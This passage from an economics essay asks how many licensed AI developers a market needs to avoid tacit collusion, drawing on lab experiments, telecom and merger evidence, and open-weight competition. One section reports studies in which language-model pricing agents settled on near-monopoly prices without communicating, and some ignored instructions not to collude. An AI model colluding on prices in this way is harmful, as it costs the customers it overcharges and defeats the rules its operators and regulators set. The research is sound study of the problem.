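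They suggest that the explanation is the unpredictability of rivals' bids. Suppose each rival has an even chance of bidding above 40. A bid of 40 then wins half the time against one rival but only one time in eight against three. A high bid is therefore reasonable against one rival but much less so against three. This uncertainty may explain part of the high price in any two-firm market, and a regulator who looked only for signs of retaliation would miss it.

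Orzen (2006), in *Counterintuitive Number Effects in Experimental Oligopolies*, measured how much repeated dealing between the same firms raises prices. He chose a market where theory predicts that, in a single round, prices rise with the number of firms. This can happen, for instance, if every firm has some loyal customers. A firm with many rivals has little hope of winning the bargain hunters, so it does better to charge its loyal customers more. When opponents changed from round to round, prices followed the prediction. When the same students stayed together, repeated dealing helped pairs collude and charge much higher prices, but groups of four charged about the same as before. By the end, prices were higher with two firms than with four, the reverse of the single-round prediction.

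### What talking adds

Asker and Nocke left open why cartel members talk so much. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested the effect of talking in an experiment with 168 students at the University of Exeter. The students acted as firms, in groups of two, four, six or eight. Computers played 300 customers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit. Production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price served everyone. Groups stayed together for at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a five-in-six chance of taking place. The students could not communicate until the second half of the experiment, when the same groups could exchange typed messages for one minute before each round. The table gives the average selling price.

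| Firms | Without talking | With talking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 94 | 43 |
| 4 | 6 | 81 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 55 | 54 |

A five-in-six chance of another round corresponds to a discount factor of 0.83. By the formula in the previous section, that is more than enough for four firms to sustain the monopoly price and just enough for six. Yet the silent groups of four sold at 6. They had lacked a way to coordinate on a high price, since their incentives did not change when the chat opened. This supports Green and colleagues' view that firms can rarely start colluding without talking. It also means that the theoretical thresholds overstate how many firms can collude tacitly.

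In silent groups of eight, the students asked an average price of 29, but the average selling price was 1. Several were apparently still trying to lead the price up, but one low-priced seller could take the whole market.

Talking raised prices most in groups of four. Pairs could keep prices fairly high without talking, and groups of eight struggled to keep an agreement even when they could make one. When firms agreed on the maximum price of 100, the agreement lasted 16 rounds on average with four firms, 11 with two and about four with six or eight. Fonseca and Normann also calculated that groups of four would most often still gain from talking if they expected a fine equal to 50 on the price. A cap of four licences might therefore give developers the strongest reason to talk to each other, though it might produce real competition if they didn't.

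Prices also stayed high after firms stopped talking. In another set of four-firm markets, Fonseca and Normann allowed messages in the first half and forbade them in the second. The average price in the silent half was 67. In groups that never talked, it rose only from about 3 in the first half to 6 in the second, so practice alone does not explain the difference. Licensed developers would have lawful reasons to meet, as executives of several AI companies did at the White House in September. The students were free to discuss prices, so the experiment does not show that a meeting about safety would have the same result. If prices did come up, however, a later ban on meetings might not restore competition.

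### The number of firms or the reward for restraint

Adding a firm to a market increases the number of people who must coordinate and changes how much each of them can gain by holding back or by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated these effects in an experiment with 360 participants who chose how much to produce in each of 20 rounds.

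In the ordinary version of the market, Hanaki and Masiliūnas found the usual pattern. Output was 2% above the benchmark with two firms and 30% above it with four. Pairs competed less than groups of four, but on average they did not restrict output below the benchmark. In a second version, the researchers adjusted the profit formula so that the collusive, benchmark and most competitive outcomes, and the gain from cheating, were the same for two, three and four firms. Average output was then within 2% of the benchmark for all three group sizes, and profits did not differ significantly between them. They conclude that competition authorities should pay more attention to incentives than to the number of firms.

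Keeping the incentives equal, however, required an unusual market. With two firms, each unit the rival produced lowered a firm's price three times as much as a unit of its own, while with four firms a rival's unit and the firm's own lowered it equally. A government that removes a developer from a real market can't adjust the others' profits in this way, so it changes both the number of firms and their incentives. The ordinary experiments are therefore the better guide to what a cap would do. The adjusted ones show why a number from one industry may not apply to another, since four firms with a great deal to gain from restraint may behave like two firms with little to gain.

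The number of firms still affected individual choices. In the adjusted markets, participants chose an output closer to the collusive level than to the benchmark in 5.8 rounds out of 20 with two firms, 4.1 with three and 3.0 with four. Pairs restricted output more often, but they also overproduced more often, and the two cancelled out in the average. When Hanaki and Masiliūnas reversed the numbering of the output options, average output changed by more than it did when they changed the number of firms.

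### Students and AI developers

Managers may behave differently from students. A 2014 experiment by Waichman and colleagues, which Hanaki and Masiliūnas review, compared the two. Without communication, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers. The rewards were also small, about £14 per person in Exeter and €18 in Heidelberg. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because the size of the profit doesn't matter in the basic theory.

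Other features of the laboratory probably make collusion easier than it would be among AI developers. Firms in experiments usually see one another's choices at once and can respond within seconds or minutes, while an AI developer may take months to learn what a rival has privately offered a large customer. Laboratory markets are also closed to newcomers, which would make them a poor guide to competition among restaurants, but a licence cap would close the AI market in the same way.

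The costs in laboratory markets are less realistic. Training a frontier model has a large upfront cost, and each additional customer adds comparatively little, so the average cost falls as sales grow. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Orland notes in *Sharing rules in Bertrand duopolies with increasing returns* that such markets are common but that experimenters have seldom studied them.

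The most important omission from these experiments is innovation. A student playing a firm can lower its price or produce more to beat the others, but cannot invent a better product or use this year's profit to pull ahead next year. The experiments are therefore evidence about how many developers would keep subscription prices competitive, but not about whether three or four developers would race to build more capable models or neglect safety together.

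### When language models set the prices

Some firms have begun to let language models set their prices. Anthropic, for instance, has let Claude run a small shop. If licensed developers let models set their subscription prices, experiments on students might be a poor guide to how many firms are needed for genuine rivalry, because copies of a language model behave much more alike than people do.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran markets in which two to five copies of a small DeepSeek model sold similar products that cost 1.00 to make. They instructed each copy to maximise its long-run profit and gave it up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. The copy then returned a price with its reasons. The copies could not communicate with each other. The researchers ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

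They report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they used the two-seller benchmark of 1.47 for every market, even though the benchmark falls as sellers are added. The table shows the benchmark and monopoly price that the same demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price charged | Benchmark | Monopoly price | Excess over benchmark | Rounds to settle |
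|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | never |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, and four priced about as far above their benchmark as two did. The figure for five is the average of the lowest price in the last round, so even the cheapest seller typically charged well above the benchmark. In short games with students, three firms already priced close to the benchmark. Extra sellers made it harder for the models to settle on a price, but they did not restore competitive prices as quickly as the published percentages suggest.

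Some of the excess may be error rather than restraint, since the models had to discover the demand curve by trial. Keppo and colleagues checked for this with two sellers. When both were instructed to care only about the current round, they charged the benchmark price of 1.47. The study did not include this check with four or five sellers.

Differences between the sellers often weakened collusion. Prices fell to 10% above the benchmark when only one of two sellers took later rounds into account, and to 7% above it when only one had access to its rival's past prices. When a language model competed against an older kind of pricing program that learns by trial and error, their prices never settled. A difference in model size had almost no effect. A larger model paired with a smaller one kept prices 21% above the benchmark, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. In a licensed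 group with one advanced developer and several weaker ones, differences in the ability of their pricing software would therefore not be enough to rule out collusion.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, kept the number of sellers at four and varied which models they ran. He used the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each provider allowed, and ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the gap between the benchmark profit and the monopoly profit, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT earned less than the benchmark profit because their prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away.

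These results contradict any simple rule that four sellers are enough to prevent collusion. Seventeen of the 20 markets with four Claude sellers ended near the monopoly profit, as did half the markets with DeepSeek. Huck and colleagues never saw this among four students. The choice of model mattered at least as much as one would expect the number of sellers to.

Mixing models did not reliably make markets more competitive. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the possible gain, more than either model did alone. The Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and the Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly leveled off while still high. Only the market with one seller of each model came close to competition, with an average price of 1.41 against a competitive benchmark of 1.33. Even in that market, three of the 20 runs ended near the monopoly profit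 and seven ended in partial collusion.

The high prices in Lee's markets also depended less on retaliation than the theory of tacit collusion would suggest. Once a market had settled, Gemini sellers cut their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this in markets shared with Gemini, where they charged 1.79 while the Gemini sellers charged 1.85, and earned more as a result. A more calculating pricing system could have undercut by more, so these prices might not survive among rivals trying hard to exploit one another. Stronger models might exploit their rivals in this way, or they might be better at sustaining collusion. Neither study tested the AI developers' most capable systems.

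A regulator could require developers to tell their pricing software not to collude, but the evidence that this works is mixed. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to two sellers running OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Few firms would willingly give an instruction that cost them almost all their profit, and an outsider could not easily check that they had. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment Lee describes, found that prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it between pairs of models, but outside enforcement did.

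How soon tacit collusion could affect AI prices depends on how often developers change them. Thirty rounds of an experiment correspond to a month if software sets a new price every day, but to fifteen years if the company revises its prices twice a year. Developers that set prices by hand would be more like the students in the experiments.

If developers automate pricing, each would probably use its own model, so a licence cap would limit the variety of pricing systems as well as the number of sellers. Two or three licensees could happen to have models that settle on high prices together, as Gemini and Claude did, and Lee's results suggest that nobody could predict this by watching each model alone. A regulator could test for it by running the developers' actual pricing systems against one another in a simulated market before allowing their use. It would have to repeat the test whenever a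 developer changed its model or instructions.

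## What real markets with few firms show

Outside the laboratory, economists can only estimate the competitive benchmark, and a high price may have causes other than collusion, such as high costs, loyal customers, or one firm being much better than the rest. Cartel members leave messages and diary entries, and sometimes one of them confesses. Firms that collude tacitly make no agreement that could be found, and they generally break no law, so there are no court files to study either.

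Comparing places that have many firms with places that have few can still mislead. Where costs are high, prices will be high and few firms will enter, so weak competition may seem to cause high prices that are really due to costs. More careful studies follow the same markets as firms enter and leave, or look for profitable moves that every firm declined to make.

### Which mergers worried the European Commission

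Competition authorities seldom have grounds to prosecute tacit collusion, but when two firms want to merge, officials must judge whether the remaining firms would collude tacitly. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, used these judgements as a substitute for direct evidence. They searched more than 2,400 merger reports that the European Commission published between 1990 and 2004 and found 62 with a serious discussion of this risk. The Commission blocked four of these mergers and imposed conditions on 21. Those 25 mergers covered 222 markets, mostly for the same or similar products in different countries. The Commission expected tacit collusion in 29 of the markets, dominance by a single firm in 89 and no problem in 104.

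Davies and Olczak attribute the different verdicts to market shares, because barriers to entry and similar conditions were probably much alike across the markets in any one merger. The Commission feared tacit collusion almost only where two firms of fairly equal size would hold most of the market. A model using only the two largest firms' combined share and the ratio of their shares reproduces 79% of its decisions. For example, if the leader had 45% of the market, the Commission would expect tacit collusion if the second firm was nearly as large, and dominance if it was small. It would expect neither if the second firm was of middling size, apparently because such a firm could constrain the leader but was too different from it to collude.

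These decisions record what officials believed would happen, and nobody observed whether it did. Those beliefs also changed. The Commission revised its merger rules in May 2004, and in 13 comparable mergers over the next three years, covering 274 markets, it cited tacit collusion in only two. American officials seem to have raised the concern far more often. The study is therefore good evidence that the Commission saw pairs of similar firms as the main danger, but much weaker evidence that three firms are safe.

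Davies and Olczak examined 41 cartels that the Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The median cartel had five members and the average was six, and the members were often of very unequal size. Only five of the 41 cartels had market shares like those that made the Commission fear tacit collusion after a merger. This fits the experiment at Exeter, where students who could exchange messages raised prices even in groups of eight. It may also reflect which cartels form and get caught, since two similar firms that can collude tacitly have no reason to risk an illegal agreement. A cap of five or six AI developers might therefore be high enough to prevent tacit collusion and still be an ordinary size for a cartel.

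In some of the merger cases, the Commission counted firms with links such as shareholdings as a single firm. Google owns a minority stake in Anthropic, so a regulator who counted this way could find fewer independent developers than licences. A small stake without control might not be enough to count two developers as one, but a cap on licences would need a rule for such stakes.

### Dentists and tyre dealers in small towns

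Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss found a way to study competition without knowing prices or costs. In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), they counted the doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated American towns. Each town was at least 20 miles from the nearest sizeable town, so most residents would use local firms.

Their method starts from the number of customers a firm needs to cover its fixed costs. Suppose a lone dentist needs a town of 2,000 people to survive. If a second dentist arrives and both charge the monopoly price, each still needs 2,000 people, so the town must have 4,000. If they compete and their profit per patient falls by half, each needs 4,000 people, so the town must have 8,000. The increase in the population needed per firm therefore indicates how much the new entrant reduces profit per customer. Once that population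 stops rising, further entrants no longer make competition tougher.

Their estimates for tyre dealers imply roughly these figures.

| Dealers | People per dealer | People in town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 925 | 1,850 |
| 3 | 1,180 | 3,550 |
| 4 | 1,230 | 4,900 |
| 5 | 1,260 | 6,300 |

When a second dealer entered, the number of people each dealer needed nearly doubled. The third dealer raised it by another 28%, and the fourth and fifth by only 4% and 2%. The pattern was similar for doctors, with almost all the change coming from the second. The fourth pharmacist still made some difference, while hardly any additional plumber did. Bresnahan and Reiss had expected the effect of entry to decline more gradually and were surprised that it faded so soon after the third firm.

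Grant, Kesternich and colleagues (2019), in *Market Size and Competition*, later showed that the early steps in such a series are hard to interpret. In a textbook market where firms choose quantities and never collude, the number of customers each firm needs rises by 12.5% with the second firm and by 18.5% with the third, even though the second firm reduces the profit margin more than the third does. They advise drawing conclusions about changes in competition only from the third entrant onwards. The flattening after three firms remains after this correction and becomes more striking, because in the same textbook market the number of customers each firm needs would still rise by 17% with the fourth firm.

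The series may flatten so early because the third firm brought prices close to cost, leaving a fourth little room to lower them further. Alternatively, the first three firms may have come to hold back from competing with each other, and the fourth did the same. The population figures alone cannot show which happened, because a stable cartel would produce the same flat line as perfect competition.

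Bresnahan and Reiss tested their results by phoning tyre dealers in 1990 to ask their prices. The average tyre cost about $55 in towns with one or two dealers and $52 in towns with four or five. In the San Francisco Bay Area, which had many dealers, it cost $46. After adjustment for brand, tyre quality and local wages, the price fell by about 8% between one dealer and five, and by another 20% between five dealers and the Bay Area. Big-city dealers may have had lower costs, so restraint among small-town dealers may not explain the whole gap. But prices levelled off in towns with three to five dealers while still well above what a crowded market could deliver, so the study is poor evidence that three firms are enough.

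Car dealers were an exception, since the fourth dealer made a large difference. Bresnahan and Reiss point out that it was typically the town's second General Motors dealer, and so the first to sell the same cars as an existing one. Similarly, an extra AI developer would matter more if its models could replace a rival's in the same job than if it served separate customers. The rest of the study applies less well to AI. Anyone with the training could open a practice in these towns, while AI developers would need a licence, and dentists did not compete by releasing a better product every few months, as AI developers do.

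### Four mobile networks or three

Mobile telephony is the closest existing parallel to a cap on AI developer licences. Mobile networks need radio frequencies, which governments license, so newcomers cannot enter at will. Most rich countries have three or four networks. Some governments have licensed a fourth, and others have allowed mergers that reduced the number from four to three.

Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2017), in *Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications*, compared 33 countries using data from 2002 to 2014. They tracked what typical customers of each country's two largest networks would pay, controlling for permanent differences between countries and the general fall in prices. Bills were about 16% lower with four networks than with two or three. The estimate for five or more was too imprecise to show whether a fifth network lowered bills further. A merger between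 two of four equal networks would raise bills by about 16% on average, with a plausible range of 8% to 25%. Because prices were falling by 2.2% a quarter, the average increase would have offset nearly two years of price declines.

Tacit collusion may not be the reason for the price rise. Removing a firm also raises the price that the remaining firms would charge without colluding, and the study does not separate the two effects. The total rise matters to customers, and so to a government choosing a cap, but a rule against collusion would reverse only the part that collusion caused.

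An extra network lowered bills by about 9%, whereas the loss of one raised them by about 4%. Genakos and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because mergers often joined smaller firms and authorities attached conditions to them, while a new network might price aggressively to win customers. If AI followed the same pattern, a government that cut six developers to four would raise prices less than it would lower them by later licensing two more, provided that the developers it removed were small.

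The same merger of equals would also raise each remaining network's investment by about 19%. Mobile companies use results like this to argue for mergers, but when a country goes from four networks to three, the remaining three must each invest 33% more to keep the total unchanged. At 19%, total investment would fall by about a tenth. Genakos and colleagues also estimated the effect on each country's total investment directly. Their results leaned towards higher investment with fewer firms but were too imprecise to settle the question. They add that three networks may use the same money more efficiently than four, because they duplicate less equipment.

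Single mergers are even harder to assess. T-Mobile and Orange merged in the Netherlands in 2007, leaving three networks. Aguzzoni and colleagues estimated that the merger raised prices by 10% to 17%, in a study that Genakos and colleagues discuss. Some of the study's results disappeared once the researchers allowed for country-specific trends, and another Dutch merger two years earlier may have contributed to the increase. The cross-country model predicts an increase of only 3.7% for this case, mainly because the merging firms were not large.

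Fewer networks may also provide better service. *Market Structure, Investment, and Technical Efficiencies in Mobile Telecommunications* (Elliott, Houngbonon and colleagues, 2025) used French data and the physics of radio transmission to simulate markets with different numbers of networks. Adding networks lowered prices but also slowed downloads, because the same frequencies carry data less efficiently when more networks share them. In an earlier version of this work, Ivaldi, Elliott and colleagues found that customers did best with a moderate number of firms. That result depends on how much customers value speed. It is consistent with the price studies, but it means that the number of firms that gives the lowest prices may not be best for customers.

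Computing power may play the same role in AI as radio spectrum does in telephony. If chips are scarce, dividing them among eight developers leaves each with smaller training runs than dividing them among four. The loss would be smaller in AI because chip makers can produce more chips, while the supply of radio spectrum is fixed.

### The fourth licence in France

France provides the best evidence that firms in a licensed market can limit competition without an agreement. Until 2012 it had three mobile networks, Orange, SFR and Bouygues Telecom. Many smaller companies also sold mobile service, but they rented capacity from the three and did little to bring prices down. Companies that build products on a frontier developer's model are in a similar position. They give customers more choice, but they cannot undercut the developers for long if the developers set the price of using the model.

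The French regulator granted a fourth licence to Free Mobile, which started selling cheap plans without long contracts in January 2012. In the months before, the three existing networks had each launched a cheap brand (Sosh, RED and B&You). Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2018), in *Market Entry, Fighting Brands and Tacit Collusion*, asked why none of them had done so earlier, since similar brands had existed for years in most other European countries.

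They estimated how French customers chose between plans, then calculated what each network would have earned with a different range of products. Even before Free arrived, any one of the three could have gained by launching a cheap brand while the other two did not. It would have lost some sales of its own expensive plans but taken more from its rivals. If each network considered only its own immediate advantage, the cost of running a second brand cannot explain why the brands appeared only after Free's entry, because any cost low enough to make them worthwhile then was also low enough to make them worthwhile before.

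Repeated dealing can explain both. If one network had launched a cheap brand, the others would have followed and all three would have lost customers from their expensive plans, so each held back. Once Free began selling cheap plans, the three had less to protect and more to gain from launching cheap brands of their own. Economists call this restraint semi-collusion, because the networks still competed on the prices of the plans they did offer.

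The evidence is indirect and depends on an estimated model of demand. In the version published in 2021, Bourreau and colleagues describe the networks' behaviour more cautiously, as consistent with a breakdown of tacit semi-collusion. The networks' history adds some support. In 2005 the French competition authority fined the three a total of €534 million for exchanging confidential sales figures and agreeing to stabilise their market shares between 2000 and 2002. That agreement may have contributed to their later restraint, just as prices stayed high among the Exeter students after the experimenters stopped them from talking.

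Customers gained about €4.6 billion from Free's entry between 2012 and 2014, equal to 7.7% of the industry's sales. Just over half of this came from Free's own plans, 31% from the three cheap brands, and only 18% from price cuts on existing plans. A study of only the largest networks' main brands, like the cross-country comparison, would miss most of the benefit. In AI, three licensed developers might likewise compete visibly on subscription prices while none offered a cheaper kind of product that all of them could supply, and a price index would not reveal that the product was missing.

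Bourreau and colleagues cite work by Miller and Weinberg on the American beer market, where a joint venture that combined the American businesses of the brewers Miller and Coors made it easier for the new company and its main rival, Anheuser-Busch, to coordinate their prices. They also cite a study by Xiao and Orazem of local broadband markets, where a fourth provider made only a marginal difference. The value of a fourth firm evidently depends on what the first three were doing and on what the newcomer offers. Free, for example, brought a new kind of plan to a market where three similar firms had been holding back.

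France may soon return to three networks. By June 2026, Orange, Bouygues Telecom and Free had agreed to buy SFR for €20.35 billion and divide its roughly 20 million subscribers among themselves (RTL, *Rachat de SFR*, 2026). The purchase consists of three linked mergers, which the French competition authority will examine (Mann, *Competition watchdog to probe French telco merger*, 2026). Telecompaper reported in July that the authority expects to need at least 18 months (*France to scrutinise takeover of SFR*). In October, Orange still hoped to complete the deal at the end of 2027, although it was waiting for court rulings in cases brought by staff representatives (Boero, *Rachat de SFR*, 2026).

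If the authority approves, the fourth licence will have kept four networks in the market for about sixteen years. A licence cap sets only the maximum number of firms, and without a rule against mergers the actual number can fall below it. The three remaining firms would include Free, which was not one of the original three, but Free no longer has a newcomer's strong incentive to undercut its rivals. The theory of repeated dealing predicts that this incentive weakens as a firm's share grows, and SFR's customers would increase Free's share.

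Frank Verboven, who worked on both the French and the cross-country study, told the American Economic Association that governments should pay more attention to removing artificial barriers to entry as well as to policing mergers. A licence cap is such a barrier. However, restraint is probably easier for mobile networks than for AI developers. Mobile networks buy equipment from the same few manufacturers and follow common technical standards, so none of them can win the market by inventing the next generation of phones. No foreign company can serve French callers without access to a French network, whereas customers of American AI developers can often turn to outside suppliers.

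### Approved credit rating agencies

Phone customers experience the quality of the service directly, whereas credit rating agencies sell a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. For many years, American investors could rely on only a few of these agencies for official purposes. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from an agency it recognised. Its staff approved agencies by letter and published no formal criteria. By 2000, after several mergers, only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch were still recognised.

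Price competition among credit rating agencies was weak. Borrowers pay for their own ratings, and most large borrowers wanted one from Moody's and another from Standard & Poor's, so neither agency had much reason to undercut the other. In the mid-2000s Moody's kept about half its revenue as operating profit. That margin does not prove tacit collusion, since the habit of buying two ratings would have supported high fees even if the agencies had competed freely on price.

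The credit rating agencies competed for borrowers' business, and some of that rivalry may have made the ratings worse. Borrowers prefer an agency that rates them generously, so a third competitor may have given the other two a reason to do so.

Credit rating agencies have a reason to be generous only because borrowers pay them. An agency that charged investors instead would gain little from generous ratings, since investors lose money when a rating is too high. The number of agencies alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of their ratings.

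Congress replaced the informal list with an open licence in 2006, and about ten agencies now hold it. The original three still account for more than nine-tenths of outstanding ratings. Investors know their scales, many contracts name them, and a new agency needs years to build a record of correct predictions. If a government capped the number of AI developers and later lifted the cap, the protected firms might stay ahead for similar reasons, although customers can test a new model in an afternoon, much faster than they can test a new rating agency.

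The ratings case is most relevant to AI safety when a safeguard protects someone other than the paying customer. A company that buys a model to write software gains little from the model's defences against bioweapons research, and may be annoyed when they block a harmless request. An additional licensee could then compete by loosening such safeguards, much as an additional agency could compete by raising its ratings. This is less likely for safeguards that protect the customer, such as those that stop a model from deleting the company's files. A regulator who tested each model before release could also limit how far developers loosened their safeguards, whereas nobody checked each bond rating before an agency published it.

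## How closed entry and fast innovation change the answer

If two petrol stations charge 1.30 for fuel that costs them 1.00, a third owner has a good reason to open across the road and charge 1.10. The first two must match the new price or lose their customers, and either way their extra profit is gone. Tacit collusion lasts only where something keeps newcomers out, such as a shortage of land, a patent, a very high starting cost or a licence they cannot get.

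The prospect of newcomers also weakens collusion before any of them arrives. A firm holds back today to protect a high profit tomorrow, and it has less reason to do so if it expects someone else to take that profit anyway. Ivaldi and colleagues work this out for two firms that share the monopoly profit. In each future round there is a chance q that a newcomer appears, sells at cost for that round and leaves, so that nobody makes a profit. The two firms can then collude only if d is at least 1/(2 − q). The same steps for n firms give

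d ≥ (n − 1)/(n − q).

If q is zero, this is the basic threshold of 1 − 1/n. If there is an even chance of entry in each round, two firms need a discount factor of 0.67 to sustain collusion, the same as three firms in a closed market. Three firms need 0.80, the same as five in a closed market, and four need 0.86, the same as seven. So if a government closed a three-firm market that had an even chance of entry in each round, it would have to license five firms to keep collusion equally hard.

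This equivalence is only a rough guide, because patient firms can keep colluding despite brief entry. At a discount factor of 0.99 per round, three firms could collude even if a newcomer spoiled 97 rounds out of 100. Under the earlier formula for drastic innovation, a newcomer that drives the existing firms out for good does far more damage to collusion. A licence cap therefore protects collusion most when it keeps out challengers that could have stayed.

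### The Airtours judgment

European judges turned this reasoning into a legal test in a merger case. In 1999 the British tour operator Airtours tried to buy a rival, First Choice, which would have left three large operators with about 80% of the British market for short-haul package holidays. The European Commission blocked the purchase, arguing that the three would tacitly collude to offer fewer holidays than customers wanted and so keep prices high. Airtours challenged the decision in the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), which annulled it in 2002.

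The Commission feared what the law calls collective dominance, in which several firms together can behave much as one dominant firm would. The court set three conditions for it, all of which the Commission had to prove. Each firm must be able to see, quickly and precisely enough, whether the others are keeping to the common policy. Each must have a lasting reason to keep to that policy itself, because it expects the others to retaliate if it departs. Customers and competitors outside the group, including future competitors, must be unable to undo the result.

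The first two conditions match the comparison firms make in the theory of repeated dealing, and the third concerns entry. Several hundred small operators also sold package holidays in Britain, none with more than 5% of the market. The Commission considered them too small to challenge three groups that owned airlines and travel agencies. The court answered that the small operators only had to be able to sell more holidays if the big three sold fewer.

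It then examined what the small operators would need. They could get aircraft seats from foreign airlines, scheduled airlines, low-cost carriers and independent charter companies. Independent agencies sold nearly 40% of the package holidays that went through travel agents, and about a fifth of all package holidays were sold by telephone or over the internet. Large tour operators from Germany or the Netherlands might also enter the market.

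The court decided only that the Commission had failed to prove that the three tour operators would not compete hard, which does not show that they would have. The judgment's treatment of outsiders is still useful for assessing a licence cap. To restrain the licensed developers' prices, an outside AI supplier needs only a model good enough for the customer's job and enough computing power to serve the customers who switch.

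### Growth with entry open or closed

The Commission had also argued that collusion was more likely because demand for package holidays would hardly grow. The court agreed that slow growth would have that effect but found that the market had grown strongly for a decade. Under the earlier formula, growth makes collusion easier when the number of firms is fixed, so the court's reasoning holds only where growth brings in new firms.

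If each firm has a discount factor of 0.70 a year, up to three price-setting firms can collude in a closed market with no growth. If profits grow by 20% a year, the effective discount factor rises to 0.84 and up to six firms can collude. If the market is open and growth attracts newcomers who wipe out the profit in three years out of five, the maximum falls back to three. In this example, growth therefore raises the number of firms that can collude only if entry is closed.

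Demand for AI has grown much faster than this. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites press figures showing that OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025 and had reached an annual rate of $25 billion by March 2026. When profits grow faster than the interest rate, the formula allows any number of firms to collude, which suggests it is unreliable for exact predictions in such a market. Still, faster growth clearly makes collusion easier when entry is closed. A government could not rely on growth to keep its licensed developers competitive, because its cap would exclude the newcomers that growth would otherwise attract.

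### What a licence cap leaves outside

How much competition a cap removes depends on the law's threshold for frontier models. If the threshold rises as the frontier advances, unlicensed companies may build models as good as last year's best and sell them cheaply. If the threshold is a fixed level of capability, most of those companies will reach it within a year or two and have to stop there. The licensed developers would then face no domestic competition above that level, even after such capability had become ordinary.

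A fixed limit on the computing power used in training falls between the two. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost halves every eight months. If that continued, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for $125 million in two years. Unlicensed companies could therefore match today's best models without exceeding the limit, though the licensed developers would have better ones by then.

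A cap also leaves suppliers that the licensing government does not control. Some are foreign companies selling access to their own models. Others offer open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. A company that hosts an open-weight model doesn't have to pay the closed developers, whereas the French companies that resold mobile service had to rent capacity from the three networks they competed with.

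The latest measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is from December 3, 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

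Other measurements mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI put the average at four months for early 2026, using an index that combines many tests. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in its earlier evaluations. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, deliberately or not, so Raschka's three months may understate the lag in a customer's actual work.

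The lag has also been longer in the past. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* estimates that open models matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release.

### When outside suppliers hold prices down

A customer choosing between a licensed developer and an outside supplier weighs the difference in price against the difference in what the models can do. Suppose an outside supplier hosts an open-weight model and charges 1.00 to process an insurance claim. If an insurer would pay 0.50 more for the licensed developers' better results, those developers can charge at most 1.50, even if they collude perfectly. A drug company with a harder problem might pay 9.00 more, so if the outside supplier also charges 1.00 for that job, the limit is 10.00. Outside suppliers therefore protect customers from collusion mainly when an older model can do the work.

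Many customers are in the first group. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, concludes in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open and closed models both suffice for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the cost of a task drops sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In September the best open model scored three points lower than the leading closed one on the index Mozilla used and cost 60% as much, so customers who chose the closed model paid about two-thirds more. Customers would pay some premium for quality even under genuine rivalry, so this gap does not show that the closed developers were colluding.

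A lower price limit does not make the licensed developers genuine rivals. Three firms that could collude at a price of 10.00 can collude just as easily at 1.50, because the size of the profit does not affect the critical discount factor. Outside suppliers make collusion less harmful and less profitable, but they end it only if they also threaten to overtake the licensed developers or take most of their customers.

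Outside suppliers also need capacity. Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing power, as Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports. It planned to publish the weights so that other organisations could host the model on their own computers. These hosts play the part that spare aircraft seats played in the Airtours case. There are plenty of them. OECD's *Developments in artificial intelligence markets* (2025) counted about 60 cloud providers selling access to AI models, each from five developers on average. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects economic statistics.)

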